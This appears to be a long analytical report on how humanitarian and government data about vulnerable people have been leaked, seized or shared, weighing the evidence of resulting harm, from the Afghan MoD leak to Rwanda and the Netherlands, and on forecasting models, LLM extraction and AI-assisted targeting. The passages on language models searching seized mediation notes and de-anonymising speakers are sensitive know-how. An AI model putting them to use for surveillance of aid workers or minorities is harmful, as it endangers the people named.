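Israel already knows a great deal about who lives in Gaza, so names alone might add little, but a staff list would also show who works for which organisation. An army could use this to avoid hitting aid workers, and a security service could use it to pressure them. As with hospital coordinates in Syria, an organisation's decision to share the list depends heavily on what it believes the recipient wants to do with it.

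7amleh argues that the WFP breach exposed the same category of data that these groups had fought to protect. Both cases involve names and ID numbers, but the breach exposed data on people who receive aid, while Israel's rule covers aid workers. A charity that refuses to submit its staff list does not protect the families on WFP's register, and it may lose access to its own patients.

### Who would control Yemen's fingerprints?

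In Yemen a similar dispute began before any data was collected. In 2018 WFP found that people were diverting food meant for families in Sanaa. It wanted to register recipients with fingerprints and other biometric data so that nobody could collect a ration in someone else's name. The Houthi authorities objected, saying that WFP's control of the data would break Yemeni law.

On 20 June 2019 WFP suspended part of its food aid in Sanaa, which affected about 850,000 people. It kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. WFP resumed the distributions after reaching an agreement that August.

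Each side had reason to distrust the other. If Houthi officials had held a fingerprint register, they would have had a new way to identify people, and WFP already suspected that local officials were deciding who received food. The Houthis' reluctance to let a foreign agency hold biometric data on millions of Yemenis was also understandable, as WFP's breach in Gaza showed seven years later. The deadlock hurt families in Sanaa, whom both sides said they were protecting.

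### The cases compared

| Case | Route | Data and people | Response | Has anyone shown misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross tracing service, 2021–22 | Theft | Names, locations and contacts of over 515,000 people | ICRC took servers offline, informed people and strengthened security | No; attacker unknown |
| WFP register in Gaza, 2026 | Theft | Names, ID numbers, phone numbers and locations for about 600,000 households | WFP told people after 17 days and suspended the application | No; attacker not publicly identified |
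| UNHCR health system, 2026 | Theft | Personal data on 660,000 people, with health data for 140,000 | UNHCR took the system offline, fixed the flaw and appealed to the attackers | No; attacker unknown |
| UN offices in Yemen, 2024–25 | Seizure | Documents, phones, servers and computers; number of people in the files unknown | UN demanded the release of staff and moved its senior humanitarian official | Not from the seized data |
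| Rohingya registration, 2018–21 | Agreed sharing | At least 830,000 names, with biometric data | UNHCR denied wrongdoing | No forced returns by June 2021, but 21 interviewed refugees had hidden |
| Israel's staff-list rule, since 2025 | Official demand | Names and other details of aid workers | Some groups registered, others refused; court challenge | Not from the submitted lists |
| Biometrics dispute in Yemen, 2019 | Official demand | Planned register of aid recipients | WFP suspended aid for about 850,000 people, then reached an agreement | No; the dispute came before the register |

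## How strong is the evidence that such data led to harm?

When a list leaks and gunmen later kill someone on it, the leak may have caused the killing, but concluding that it did depends on four separate claims, which people often treat as one.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Outsiders could get the data | Server logs, a copy online, an admission by the holder |
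| Possession | A hostile actor got them | Transfer records, a copy in that actor's files |
| Use | It relied on them to choose or find people | Orders, marked-up lists, testimony from interrogators or prisoners |
| Added harm | People came to harm who would otherwise have been safe | A comparison with similar people whose data stayed private, or proof that the attackers had no other way to find the victim |

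WFP's Gaza register was stolen, and Myanmar had Bangladesh's lists of Rohingya refugees, but neither fact shows that anyone used the data to cause harm. The UN inquiry in Syria found that Russia had the coordinates of several aid sites that bombs later hit, but it did not find that anyone had used them to choose a target.

Use of the data can leave small traces. If an agency misspelled a woman's name and an interrogator later read out the same misspelling, he had probably seen the agency's file or something copied from it. Showing that the data led to additional harm is harder because it depends on what the attackers would have done without the data. They might have found the same people anyway by asking a neighbour, paying an informer or checking a police register.

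Some witnesses also have good reason to stay silent. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter for British forces, said that the Taliban had killed people and threatened to kill their relatives if they talked about it. An aid agency may prefer not to investigate because it could discover that its own records led to a death. If it does investigate, it might endanger witnesses by visiting them.

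### The Dutch population registers

Historians can sometimes find more evidence, because a defeated government leaves files behind and survivors can speak more freely. Before Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident that included their religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge, and Jews' cards carried a J. In Amsterdam, municipal staff drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews, and about 5,000 of them survived.

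The German occupiers of the Netherlands certainly had and used its population registers, but historians disagree about how much harm the registers added. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) partly blames the Dutch registration system for the high death rate among Jews in the Netherlands, which was about 73%, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. But the Germans also had lists of Jews in Belgium and France, and the three countries differed in many other ways, including who ran the occupation and how soon people could find hiding places.

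Marnix Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, found that survival also varied widely within the Netherlands. He linked this partly to how fiercely the local German security police hunted for Jews in hiding. A register that every municipality kept can't explain differences between municipalities, but it could still have raised the number of deaths in all of them. A comparison within the country would not reveal that effect.

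The Dutch resistance thought the records mattered. In March 1943 a group set fire to Amsterdam's population registry, but destroyed only part of it, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. The registers probably made round-ups faster and false papers riskier to use, but nobody can say how many of those killed in the Holocaust would have survived without them.

### Identity cards in Rwanda

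Belgian colonial officials introduced identity cards showing ethnicity in Rwanda in the 1930s, and the country kept them after independence. At least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, died in the 1994 genocide. Militiamen at roadblocks asked travellers for their cards and usually killed those whose cards were marked "Tutsi". In *Group Classification on National ID Cards* (2001), Jim Fussell, a campaigner for genocide prevention, argued that no other factor contributed more to the speed and scale of the killing.

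That probably gives the identity cards too much weight. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006), and he stresses how well people in the Rwandan countryside knew each other. People who had lived beside a family for years didn't need to see a card to know its ethnicity. The cards mattered more on the roads and in towns, where killers met strangers.

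Alison Des Forges's *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), a detailed history of the genocide, reports that militiamen judged travellers who had no card by their height and features, and killed some Hutu whom they took for Tutsi. If the cards had not existed, militiamen would probably have let more Tutsi through and killed more Hutu by mistake, but the killing in villages might have changed little.

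### The 1940 US census

In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, out of their homes and into camps. The Census Bureau gave the army 1940 census counts of Japanese Americans in each small area and lent it a senior statistician. The counts did not identify individuals, so this was a group harm. In its report on the removal, the army described the census as its most important single source of information before the removal.

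*Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2007) presents documents showing that in August 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A wartime law allowed the disclosure, but it disproves the Bureau's claim, maintained for decades, that it had kept individual answers confidential. The paper reports no proof that the Bureau gave the army names for the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

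The army's removal of Japanese Americans would almost certainly have gone ahead without the census counts. The army put up notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry in a district to report, and most people obeyed. The FBI had used its own lists to arrest many community leaders just after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The census counts helped the army plan how many people to move from each area, so they probably made the removal quicker and more thorough.

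### The records left in Afghanistan

The two best-known recent cases come from Afghanistan. They involve military and government records, not aid data, so they provide little evidence of how often aid data lead to harm. They are still useful for testing the four claims.

When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they inherited the old government's files. In *The Independent Policy Review*, an official British study, Rimmer (2025) lists among them the payroll, pension, service, bank and military hospital records of soldiers and police. One American-funded pay system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields, including some about family members and tribal elders. Rimmer writes that the government's biometric databases are also "believed" to have passed to the Taliban.

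There is good evidence that the Taliban used the old government's employment records. For a report published in November 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 67 witnesses and documented the killing or enforced disappearance of more than 100 former members of the security forces in four provinces between 15 August and 31 October. It found that the Taliban had used these records to identify people for arrest and execution.

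The evidence on biometrics is weaker. Rimmer's only example of the Taliban using them is from 2016, when insurgents hijacked a bus and used a fingerprint scanner to pick out soldiers. Like Rwandan identity cards, fingerprints would be most useful for identifying a stranger on the road, and they would work even if he gave a false name.

It is hard to say how many of the victims would have been safe without the records. Many former soldiers lived among people who knew their jobs. Others identified themselves, because the Taliban told surrendering troops to register for letters guaranteeing their safety. Human Rights Watch reported that the Taliban detained and killed some of them within days of their registration. The records may have increased the danger most for secret informants, whose neighbours may not have known about their work. According to Rimmer, the Taliban also obtained information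 on people who might have informed for the old intelligence service.

### The British spreadsheet

In February 2022 an official at the UK Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It appeared to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because their work with British forces had put them in danger. The file also contained hidden details of more than 18,500 other applications, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), the advocacy group AfghanEvac's summary of a parliamentary inquiry. The ministry learned of the leak on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted details of ten people.

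On 1 September a judge banned anyone from reporting the leak or revealing that the ban existed. Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, explains why he extended the ban that November. The ministry saw a real risk that publicity would lead the Taliban to the file, and that many thousands of people could then be killed or injured. He lifted the ban on 15 July 2025, after a review by Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, reached a very different conclusion.

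Rimmer found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the file. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the file would be the decisive piece of information prompting them to act, mainly because they already had large amounts of data from the old government and by 2025 were mostly pursuing people who threatened their rule at the time. Chamberlain summarises this as the Taliban probably already having the file's key information, which does not mean they had the file itself.

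Rimmer wrote that killings of former officials continued and that a person might be at higher risk if the file confirmed to neighbours that he had worked with foreign forces. When MPs asked him in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) what he meant by "unlikely", he said he had deliberately not put a percentage on it.

His method had several weaknesses. He relied mostly on interviews and public reports, and he could not tell some interviewees about the leak because of secrecy. He looked at the file but did not examine it line by line or assess different groups of applicants separately. One source told him the Taliban were running a campaign of revenge and named a unit that hunted Afghan special forces. He sought corroboration, found none, and accepted what everyone else had told him.

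The lack of separate assessments matters a great deal. Sara de Jong, a politics professor who helps run a charity for Afghan interpreters, told the Defence Committee that the old Afghan government had held no data on interpreters, drivers and mechanics employed by the British Army. If so, the Taliban could not have inherited such records from it. Hottak added that many people had hidden their work even from close relatives. A leaked application could therefore reveal something new about them. Rimmer replied to the Committee that the Taliban had a lot of information about people who had supported foreign forces, but he had not checked how much of it covered these groups.

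His argument is therefore much stronger for a soldier on the Afghan state's payroll than for a driver who had told nobody about his job.

### What affected Afghans reported

A survey of 350 Afghans by the charity Refugee Legal Support, with de Jong and the criminologist Victoria Canning, suggests much more serious harm. Of those surveyed, 231 said the ministry had told them that their data had leaked. Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* reports that 200 of the 231 (87%) described risks to themselves or threats to their families, ranging from house searches to killings. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that 49 of the 231 (21%) attributed the killing of a relative or colleague to the leak.

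These figures come from respondents' own reports, and two people may have described the same death. The 231 respondents are equivalent to just over 1% of the roughly 18,800 main applicants in the file, and people who had suffered most may have been more willing to answer. The dead, and people in hiding without internet access, could not answer. The survey can show that many people in the file were in danger and blamed the leak, but not how much danger they would have faced without it.

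Even witnesses who were very critical of the ministry could not show that the leak had led to Taliban reprisals. Hottak told the Defence Committee about an interpreter who had moved his father to Iran for safety but left an uncle in the family home. A few days later the Taliban raided the house and killed the uncle. Hottak could not prove that the leak had caused this or any other attack. David Williams, a journalist who had followed the story from the start, said that the Taliban had punished people on the list since the leak, but that he could not say the list was the reason.

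The ban on reporting made it harder to establish what had caused any harm. A family that learned of the leak in July 2025 had to recall two or three years of phone calls, visits and arrests. De Jong compared this to giving people details of a crime five years later and asking them to work out how events were connected.

The survey provides better evidence of harm that didn't depend on the Taliban having the file. Of the 231, 207 said the leak had affected their physical or mental health. Many of them were probably already anxious, but learning that a government had lost their details could itself frighten them.

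According to AfghanEvac, the Defence Committee judged in July 2026 that Rimmer's review fairly reflected the evidence he had received but was not conclusive about the risk. The Committee had heard from a wider range of people who described continuing or increasing attacks on Afghans associated with Britain.

### What records would settle the question?

If the Taliban had used the British file to kill people on a large scale, killings would probably have risen after they obtained it, and people in the file would probably make up an unusually large share of the dead. Rimmer looked for a systematic campaign and found little sign of one, which is evidence against a very large effect. But his interviews could easily have missed twenty extra deaths, because the Taliban have crushed the press and were still killing former officials for other reasons.

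The British government's response also makes the leak's effect harder to judge. By May 2025, the government had moved 16,156 affected people to the UK. Some of them might have died if they had stayed, so a low death toll doesn't show that the leak was harmless.

A better test would compare people in the file with similar people outside it. Suppose that in one year attackers killed 12 of 1,000 people in the file and 8 of 1,000 people outside it. If the groups were otherwise alike, the leak would account for about four deaths, though we could not tell which four. Chance could also produce that gap, since the difference between the groups would typically vary by about $\sqrt{12+8}\approx4.5$ deaths. With 18,800 people in each group and the same death rates, there would be about 226 and 150 deaths. That gap of about 75 would be nearly four times the typical variation of 19, so chance would be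 a poor explanation. Among 231 people, the higher rate would produce only about three deaths a year, far too few to detect the difference.

Afghans who applied after February 2022 could form a comparison group, because the scheme stayed open but the leaked file could not have included them. They would be an imperfect match, since some may have waited to apply because they felt safer, and all had survived the first months of Taliban rule.

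To make this comparison, the ministry would need an exact copy of the leaked file, a record of everyone known to have received it, and regular checks on people in both groups. For each attack, an investigator would need to record the date, what the attackers said they knew, and who else could have told them. It would be much stronger evidence if an interrogator quoted a detail that appeared only on an application form than if he knew a man's old job.

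Little of this seems to have happened. In August 2025 an MP asked what the ministry had done to monitor the leak's effect on the people in the file. The minister began the answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Afghanistan* (2025), by citing Rimmer's view that human rights in Afghanistan were dire regardless of the leak. The government set up a phone line, but AfghanEvac reports that it operated only in English and largely sent callers back to automated tools. De Jong told Forces News that affected Afghans had no central point for reporting threats. The Defence Committee has since asked the government to publish a process for periodically reassessing the risks to applicants, and to report at least once a year on how the results affect its policy.

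A register of threats would itself be very dangerous if it leaked, because it would show who had survived an attack, where they were hiding and who had helped them. An independent body outside Afghanistan could hold it and store names separately from the accounts of what happened.

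## What do forecasting models and language models add to the risk?

The harms described so far begin with a record that already exists, such as an identity card or a leaked list of applicants. Forecasting models use records of past events to estimate where people will fight or flee next, and turning text into such records takes much less work with language models. Aid agencies and security services can both use these tools. There is good evidence that some governments have used similar software against people, but very little evidence that they put humanitarian data into it.

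### How a conflict forecast is made

The best-known public system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system predicts each month how many people will die in conflicts that involve a state, from 1 to 36 months ahead. These predictions cover whole countries, as well as squares of 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East.

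In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues describe a model of this kind that they built at the German armed forces' university in Munich. They divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares. For each square and month since 1990, they had UCDP's count of deaths and data on earlier violence, population, geography, natural resources, climate and, to some extent, the economy. Their software searched these data for combinations of conditions that tended to come before deaths.

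The model then estimates the chance that anyone will die in a square in a given month. A second part of the model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people will die. Together they produce 1,000 possible outcomes for each square. If the chance of deaths is 3%, about 970 of the outcomes are zero and the other 30 are various death tolls.

Such forecasts rely heavily on past violence because few other data exist for every grid square and change from month to month. A government may, for example, publish unemployment figures only once a year and only for the whole country. The forecasts are therefore better at predicting where people will die than when.

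### How good are the forecasts?

Deaths are very rare at this scale. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the 13,110 squares, or about 50, had any. This makes it hard to beat a forecast of no deaths anywhere. On the main measure of error, that forecast scored 0.2236 for 2023 and Mittermaier and colleagues' model scored 0.2147, only 4% lower. Their simulations suggest that such small gaps can reflect real improvements in the places with fighting. VIEWS also tested models on events that happened after the teams had submitted their forecasts, and theirs was the best of those that made forecasts for squares.

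The model still made bad mistakes. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the outcomes it predicted were zero, but many people then died there. It also gave some quiet squares a raised risk because they were close to active fighting.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example of false alarms along the Kenya-Somalia border. For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths.

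Forecasts for whole countries are easier. PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, though repeating the previous year's list would probably have got several right too. For 2026, VIEWS projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The Sudan figure had more than doubled in a month, so a planner who used the earlier forecast would have prepared for a much smaller war.

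### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose that 20 of a region's 1,000 districts will see violence next month. A model correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 districts that will stay quiet. Only 16 of its 114 warnings, or 14%, are right, even though it found 80% of the violent districts and wrongly flagged just 10% of the quiet ones.

In general, the share of warnings that are right is

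$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the base rate (the share of all districts that will see violence), $s$ is the share of violent districts that the model flags, and $f$ is the share of quiet districts that it flags. Here $b$ is 0.02, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1. If 200 of the districts were going to see violence instead of 20, the same model would issue 160 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. A model that someone tested in a country at war can therefore perform much worse in a mostly peaceful one.

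Real forecasts show a similar gap. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) rates a randomly chosen violent case as riskier than a randomly chosen quiet one about 93% of the time. But its average precision, roughly the share of correct warnings averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, was only 0.27 over a 36-month forecast. Only the best version of VIEWS did slightly better.

A warning that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because in the example a flagged district is seven times as likely to see violence as an average one. But there are about six false alarms for every correct warning, so acting on the warnings is worthwhile only if the response does more than six times as much good in a violent district as it does harm in a quiet one.

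Mediation can often meet that test. If a team visits all 114 districts, 98 of the trips are unnecessary, though some of those may still help to settle a quarrel over a well. The visits can also do some harm, because neighbours may suspect the people who meet the team of being informers.

Raids are very unlikely to meet it. If police detained ten people in each flagged district, they would detain 980 people in places where nothing was going to happen. They would also detain 160 people in the violent districts, without knowing whether any of them was planning violence. The raids could also start fighting in a quiet district. The clashes would then enter the event data, making the original warning look correct and raising the district's risk in the next forecast. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding* warns that predictions of war can fulfil themselves in a similar way, for example if people flee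 and this raises tensions.

### Has anyone acted on such warnings?

A public forecast for a square of about 3,000 square kilometres names nobody, and an army already fighting there probably knows more about the danger than it could learn from the forecast. The forecast could be more useful to a ministry deciding where to send troops in a region it knows poorly. Troops can protect people as well as repress them, so such a deployment would not by itself be misuse.

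Defence agencies have paid for forecasting. Albrecht (2023), in *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention*, lists the US military's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System and a British project called GUARD, which aims to help peacekeepers by predicting urban conflict a year ahead. He doesn't report that either led to an arrest or a deployment.

Documented use for prevention is also hard to find. Albrecht writes that the UN had not turned SAGE, its peacekeepers' incident database, into a forecasting tool, partly because of uneven data and partly because of privacy. Local informants supply some of the UN's information, and fighters would have a new reason to attack informants if they believed such reports had led the UN to put peacekeepers in their way. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* reports that researchers and practitioners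 at a conference in Stockholm in June 2026 were still asking whether the field was closing the gap between warning and action.

Record-keeping could also misdirect a response. In Albrecht's example, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo merged many separate Mayi-Mayi militias into one category to simplify a form. A model trained on those records could wrongly predict one militia's actions from another's attacks. Soldiers might detain the wrong people before discovering the mistake, whereas a mediator could discover it by talking to the groups.

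The clearest evidence of software warnings leading to mass detention comes from Xinjiang in western China, where the forecasts are about individuals rather than districts. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines surveillance data and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

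Two-thirds of the flagged people therefore lost their freedom, and the bulletin gives no sign that anyone checked how many would have committed violence. The police had their own surveillance data and did not need an aid agency's. The case shows what a government can do with a software-generated list of suspects, but it does not show that public conflict forecasts lead to arrests.

### Forecasts of refugees and the EU's borders

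Aid agencies forecast displacement so they can order food and tents before people arrive. *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* (Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) describes models that use earlier movements, conflict events, food prices and mobile phone records. Taxi fares between cities might also help, because they could rise when many people want to leave. A border force could use the same forecasts to decide where to send patrols.

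The EU spent about five million euros on ITFLOWS, a project that developed a forecasting tool called the EUMigraTool. *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) explains how the tool works. Software collects news headlines about a country from GDELT, translates them into English and sorts them by topic. A neural network combines the topics with past asylum applications to estimate how many people from that country will apply for asylum in a given EU state the next month. If the tool predicted 100 to 150 arrivals from Mali in Italy, 60% of them women, charities could prepare suitable beds and supplies.

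The paper, by the project's coordinator and a technical colleague, reports that the tool's accuracy is "up to 80%". The test used the median monthly error for each route, so half of the monthly errors were at least as large as the reported figure. The tool was most accurate on busy routes.

The project's own ethics advisers warned about misuse early on. Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes two internal reports from January and June 2021. One said that EU governments might use the data to "create ghettos of migrants" and that authorities might identify migrants and punish them for irregularities. In September 2021 Alexandra Xanthaki, a member of the ethics board, complained that the technical staff seemed to be ignoring six months of work on human rights. Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who sat on the project's board of users, feared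 that governments would use the information to "throw up more barbed wire".

Frontex, the EU's border agency, had supplied data and taken a close interest in the project. The coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, told Disclose that nobody would misuse the tool and that it would help governments allocate resources better when people arrived. The project later objected that the internal reports were only drafts that the European Commission had not approved. Their draft status is a reason not to treat their wording as the project's final view, but it doesn't show that the warnings were wrong.

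A month after the article, *GEN-Requirement No.6* (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022) reported on the work of the project's Independent Ethics Board. The board asked for measures against misuse, an audit plan and a clear account of the tool's limits, adding that "a disclaimer cannot be considered an explanation". It also pointed out that someone with no bad intentions could do serious harm by relying on a wrong forecast. For example, a town might turn away volunteers because the tool predicted few arrivals.

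In Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, civil society groups asked the project to stop using the tool. They thought authorities would probably use it to stop people crossing borders.

Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos reply that the tool is only for humanitarian organisations, that its models use no personal data, and that the project approves each user individually. Seventeen charities in Spain, Italy and Greece had tested it. These limits would make it harder for a border force to get an account, but they don't fully control who receives the forecasts. In the same paper, they advertise open-access reports for policymakers every six months. The official project summary on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists better use of resources "at the EU borders" among the reasons for predicting migration. In 2022, the Italian Red Cross told Disclose that Italian authorities would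 use the project's information to analyse migration routes.

ITFLOWS involved data from humanitarian organisations. The Italian Red Cross interviewed 30 migrants for the project, and Oxfam's Italian branch also helped. Disclose reported that such interviews, which could cover a person's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, supplied important information for the software. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos say that some components used identifiable data during training but that these data never reached the tool.

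None of these accounts describes a border force using the tool to stop anyone. A monthly total for a whole country would also be of little use for predicting where a boat will land, and Frontex already collects its own data on crossings. The forecasts would probably be more useful to a government that wanted to justify a new fence or a larger patrol budget months in advance.

### What language models change

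Forecasts and network maps require structured data, and extracting it from reports used to take a great deal of human work. If a coder needs ten minutes for each report, 100,000 reports take more than nine years of full-time work. At one cent a report, a language model would do the job for 1,000 dollars, probably within days. It can also read many languages that the coder doesn't know.

A language model can extract an incident's date, place, type and actors from text, as well as ties between people. From a sentence about a trader who carried a commander's letter to his cousin, it could record three people, a family relationship and a message. Doing this over thousands of pages would produce much of a stakeholder map without interviews, though it would miss ties that nobody had written down.

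Some sensitive material has been fairly safe because few people had the time or language skills to read it. Police who seized ten years of a mediation team's notes in a minority language would once have needed trusted translators and months of reading. With a language model, they could search the notes in an afternoon for everyone who had criticised a certain general. This is a projection, and nobody has publicly documented a security service doing it with an aid agency's files. Language models can also help identify anonymous speakers, so removing names from such notes gives less protection than it did.

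Automatic extraction introduces its own errors. If two men named Hassan live in different villages and the software treats them as one person, the map will show a single Hassan with friends in both places. He will have high betweenness and look like an important go-between, although neither man has met anyone from the other village. A mediator would notice the mistake at the first meeting, but an analyst working only from the map might not.

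### A test on reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how well language models classify conflict reports. They asked models to sort 1,000 of ACLED's event descriptions from each country into six types, such as battles, protests and attacks on civilians, and compared the answers with ACLED's labels.

| Models | Correct in Cameroon | Correct in Nigeria |
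|---|---|---|
| Four small general-purpose models | 62–70% | 65–79% |
| Two models trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED | 94–96% | 97% |

The general models' mistakes were systematic. Google's Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon (18%) as attacks on civilians, but labelled none of the 362 actual attacks on civilians as battles. A monitoring group that relied on it would sometimes accuse armed forces of attacking civilians when they had been fighting each other.

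Some models also treated state forces and other armed groups differently. In Nigeria, the model Mistral recognised attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out. Llama wrongly labelled events as attacks on civilians 17.7 points more often when they involved non-state groups. But in Cameroon, the model OLMo was better at recognising attacks by state forces, so the bias didn't always favour the state.

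Every model used the label "violence against civilians" less often for events involving state forces. Muki and Owolabi treat this as a further sign of bias, but it is weaker evidence because most of the gap probably reflects what ACLED recorded. In Nigeria, the two specially trained models showed a gap of 31–32 points even though they agreed with ACLED on 97% of events.

Wording also affected the answers. Adding "unprovoked" to a description from Nigeria changed the label in 21% of 114 trials, compared with 4% for neutral changes. In Cameroon, adding "violating human rights" changed it in four of only six trials. A government or armed group that gets its own wording into news reports could therefore influence the data.

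The tested versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so these error rates are a poor guide to what the best models can do. Small models still matter because an organisation can run them on its own computers and keep sensitive text away from outside companies. The results after further training show that they can become very accurate at a narrow task. A security service with many labelled police reports could presumably train one in the same way.

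### Accounts that asked for help with surveillance

AI companies have reported that people sought help from language models to monitor critics and minorities. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had used its model for help with code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media. The users said the tool would send Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models.

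In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs' travel by comparing transport bookings with police records. The proposal is not evidence that anyone built such a system. Another banned user tried to find out who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, but the model provided only public information and did not identify the funders.

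OpenAI's February 2026 report contains stronger evidence of actual repression. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports about operations against critics abroad. According to these reports, operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident in the United States. The user also described spreading a false rumour that a dissident had died, and OpenAI found that such a rumour did circulate in 2023. ChatGPT was mainly a writing aid, and the operators could have harassed their targets without it.

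These cases involve social media posts, travel bookings and police records, and OpenAI did not report that any of the users had humanitarian data. The cases also can't show how common such misuse is, because a company can examine accounts on its own service but can't see what a police force does with a downloaded model.

### Software that helps to choose targets

The most detailed reporting on AI and target selection concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that used machine learning to score how likely Gaza's residents were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

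According to the officers, a sample check found that about 10% of the people marked were not militants. If that rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

The possible warning signs included frequently changing phones or addresses, which displaced families also do. The officers said the system sometimes marked police, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. An aid worker who regularly phones local officials could look suspicious for similar reasons.

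The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to check each target independently. The military and the officers agree that software organised information about suspects, but disagree about how much its output determined who died. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but the officers spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

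The US military also uses AI to find targets. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that its Maven programme had helped locate targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, which by then included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested and ranked targets in Iran. These reports, like +972's account of Lavender, concern a military's own intelligence, and none links a strike to an aid agency's records.

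Because militaries keep the inputs secret, outsiders can't rule out that some humanitarian data reached these systems. A stolen aid register could help a system like Lavender connect a displaced man's new phone number to his name. An analyst who spent more than 20 seconds checking could also use the register to catch a mistake, such as by finding that the phone now belongs to a widow with four children.

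## What do humanitarian data rules and the law require, and are they followed?

The agencies that lost or shared aid data in Gaza and Bangladesh already had rules for protecting it. Such rules come from guidance agreed across the humanitarian sector, organisations' own policies and law. The sector's guidance covers almost every kind of data in aid operations, but nobody can enforce it. Data protection law gives some people a remedy, but it covers only personal data, and UN bodies are generally immune from it. A family's details can therefore have strong legal protection when one organisation holds them and very little when its local partner does.

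### The sector's common guidance

The IASC first endorsed its guidance on data responsibility in February 2021 and revised it in 2023. Several of its 12 principles resemble data protection law: organisations should collect only the data they need for a defined purpose, keep sensitive data confidential and delete data they no longer need. Others concern running a large relief operation, such as coordinating with partners and keeping data accurate. Most of the principles apply to non-personal data, such as a map of clinics, as well as to personal data, such as a list of patients.

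The principles can conflict. IASC gives the example of an online dashboard with both sensitive and harmless data, which confidentiality is a reason to restrict and transparency a reason to open. The developer therefore sets access separately for each layer. When a conflict can't be neatly resolved, organisations should choose whatever does affected people the most good, which leaves a lot to their judgement. The law and an organisation's own policy take precedence over any principle that conflicts with them. This matters when a government demands a list, because the law may be that government's own.

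The guidance doesn't cover personnel files or other office records, so it offers aid groups little help with a demand such as Israel's for the names of their staff.

IASC recommends action at three levels. The leaders of the whole response should review existing protections, agree on common rules for sharing data and record incidents. Groups that coordinate one field of work, such as health or shelter, should adapt those rules to their own data. Each organisation should assess its own projects, sign agreements before it shares sensitive data and decide in advance what staff should do if something goes wrong.

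### How the rules would work in Syria

Suppose a charity in Syria wants to register 600 families whose homes need repair. It plans to record each home's coordinates and note which households are headed by women. Under the IASC guidance, the leaders of the humanitarian response should already have carried out a diagnostic, a yearly review of which protections are in place or missing. They should also have a registry of who is collecting what data. The charity checks this registry first, because another organisation may have already surveyed the same families.

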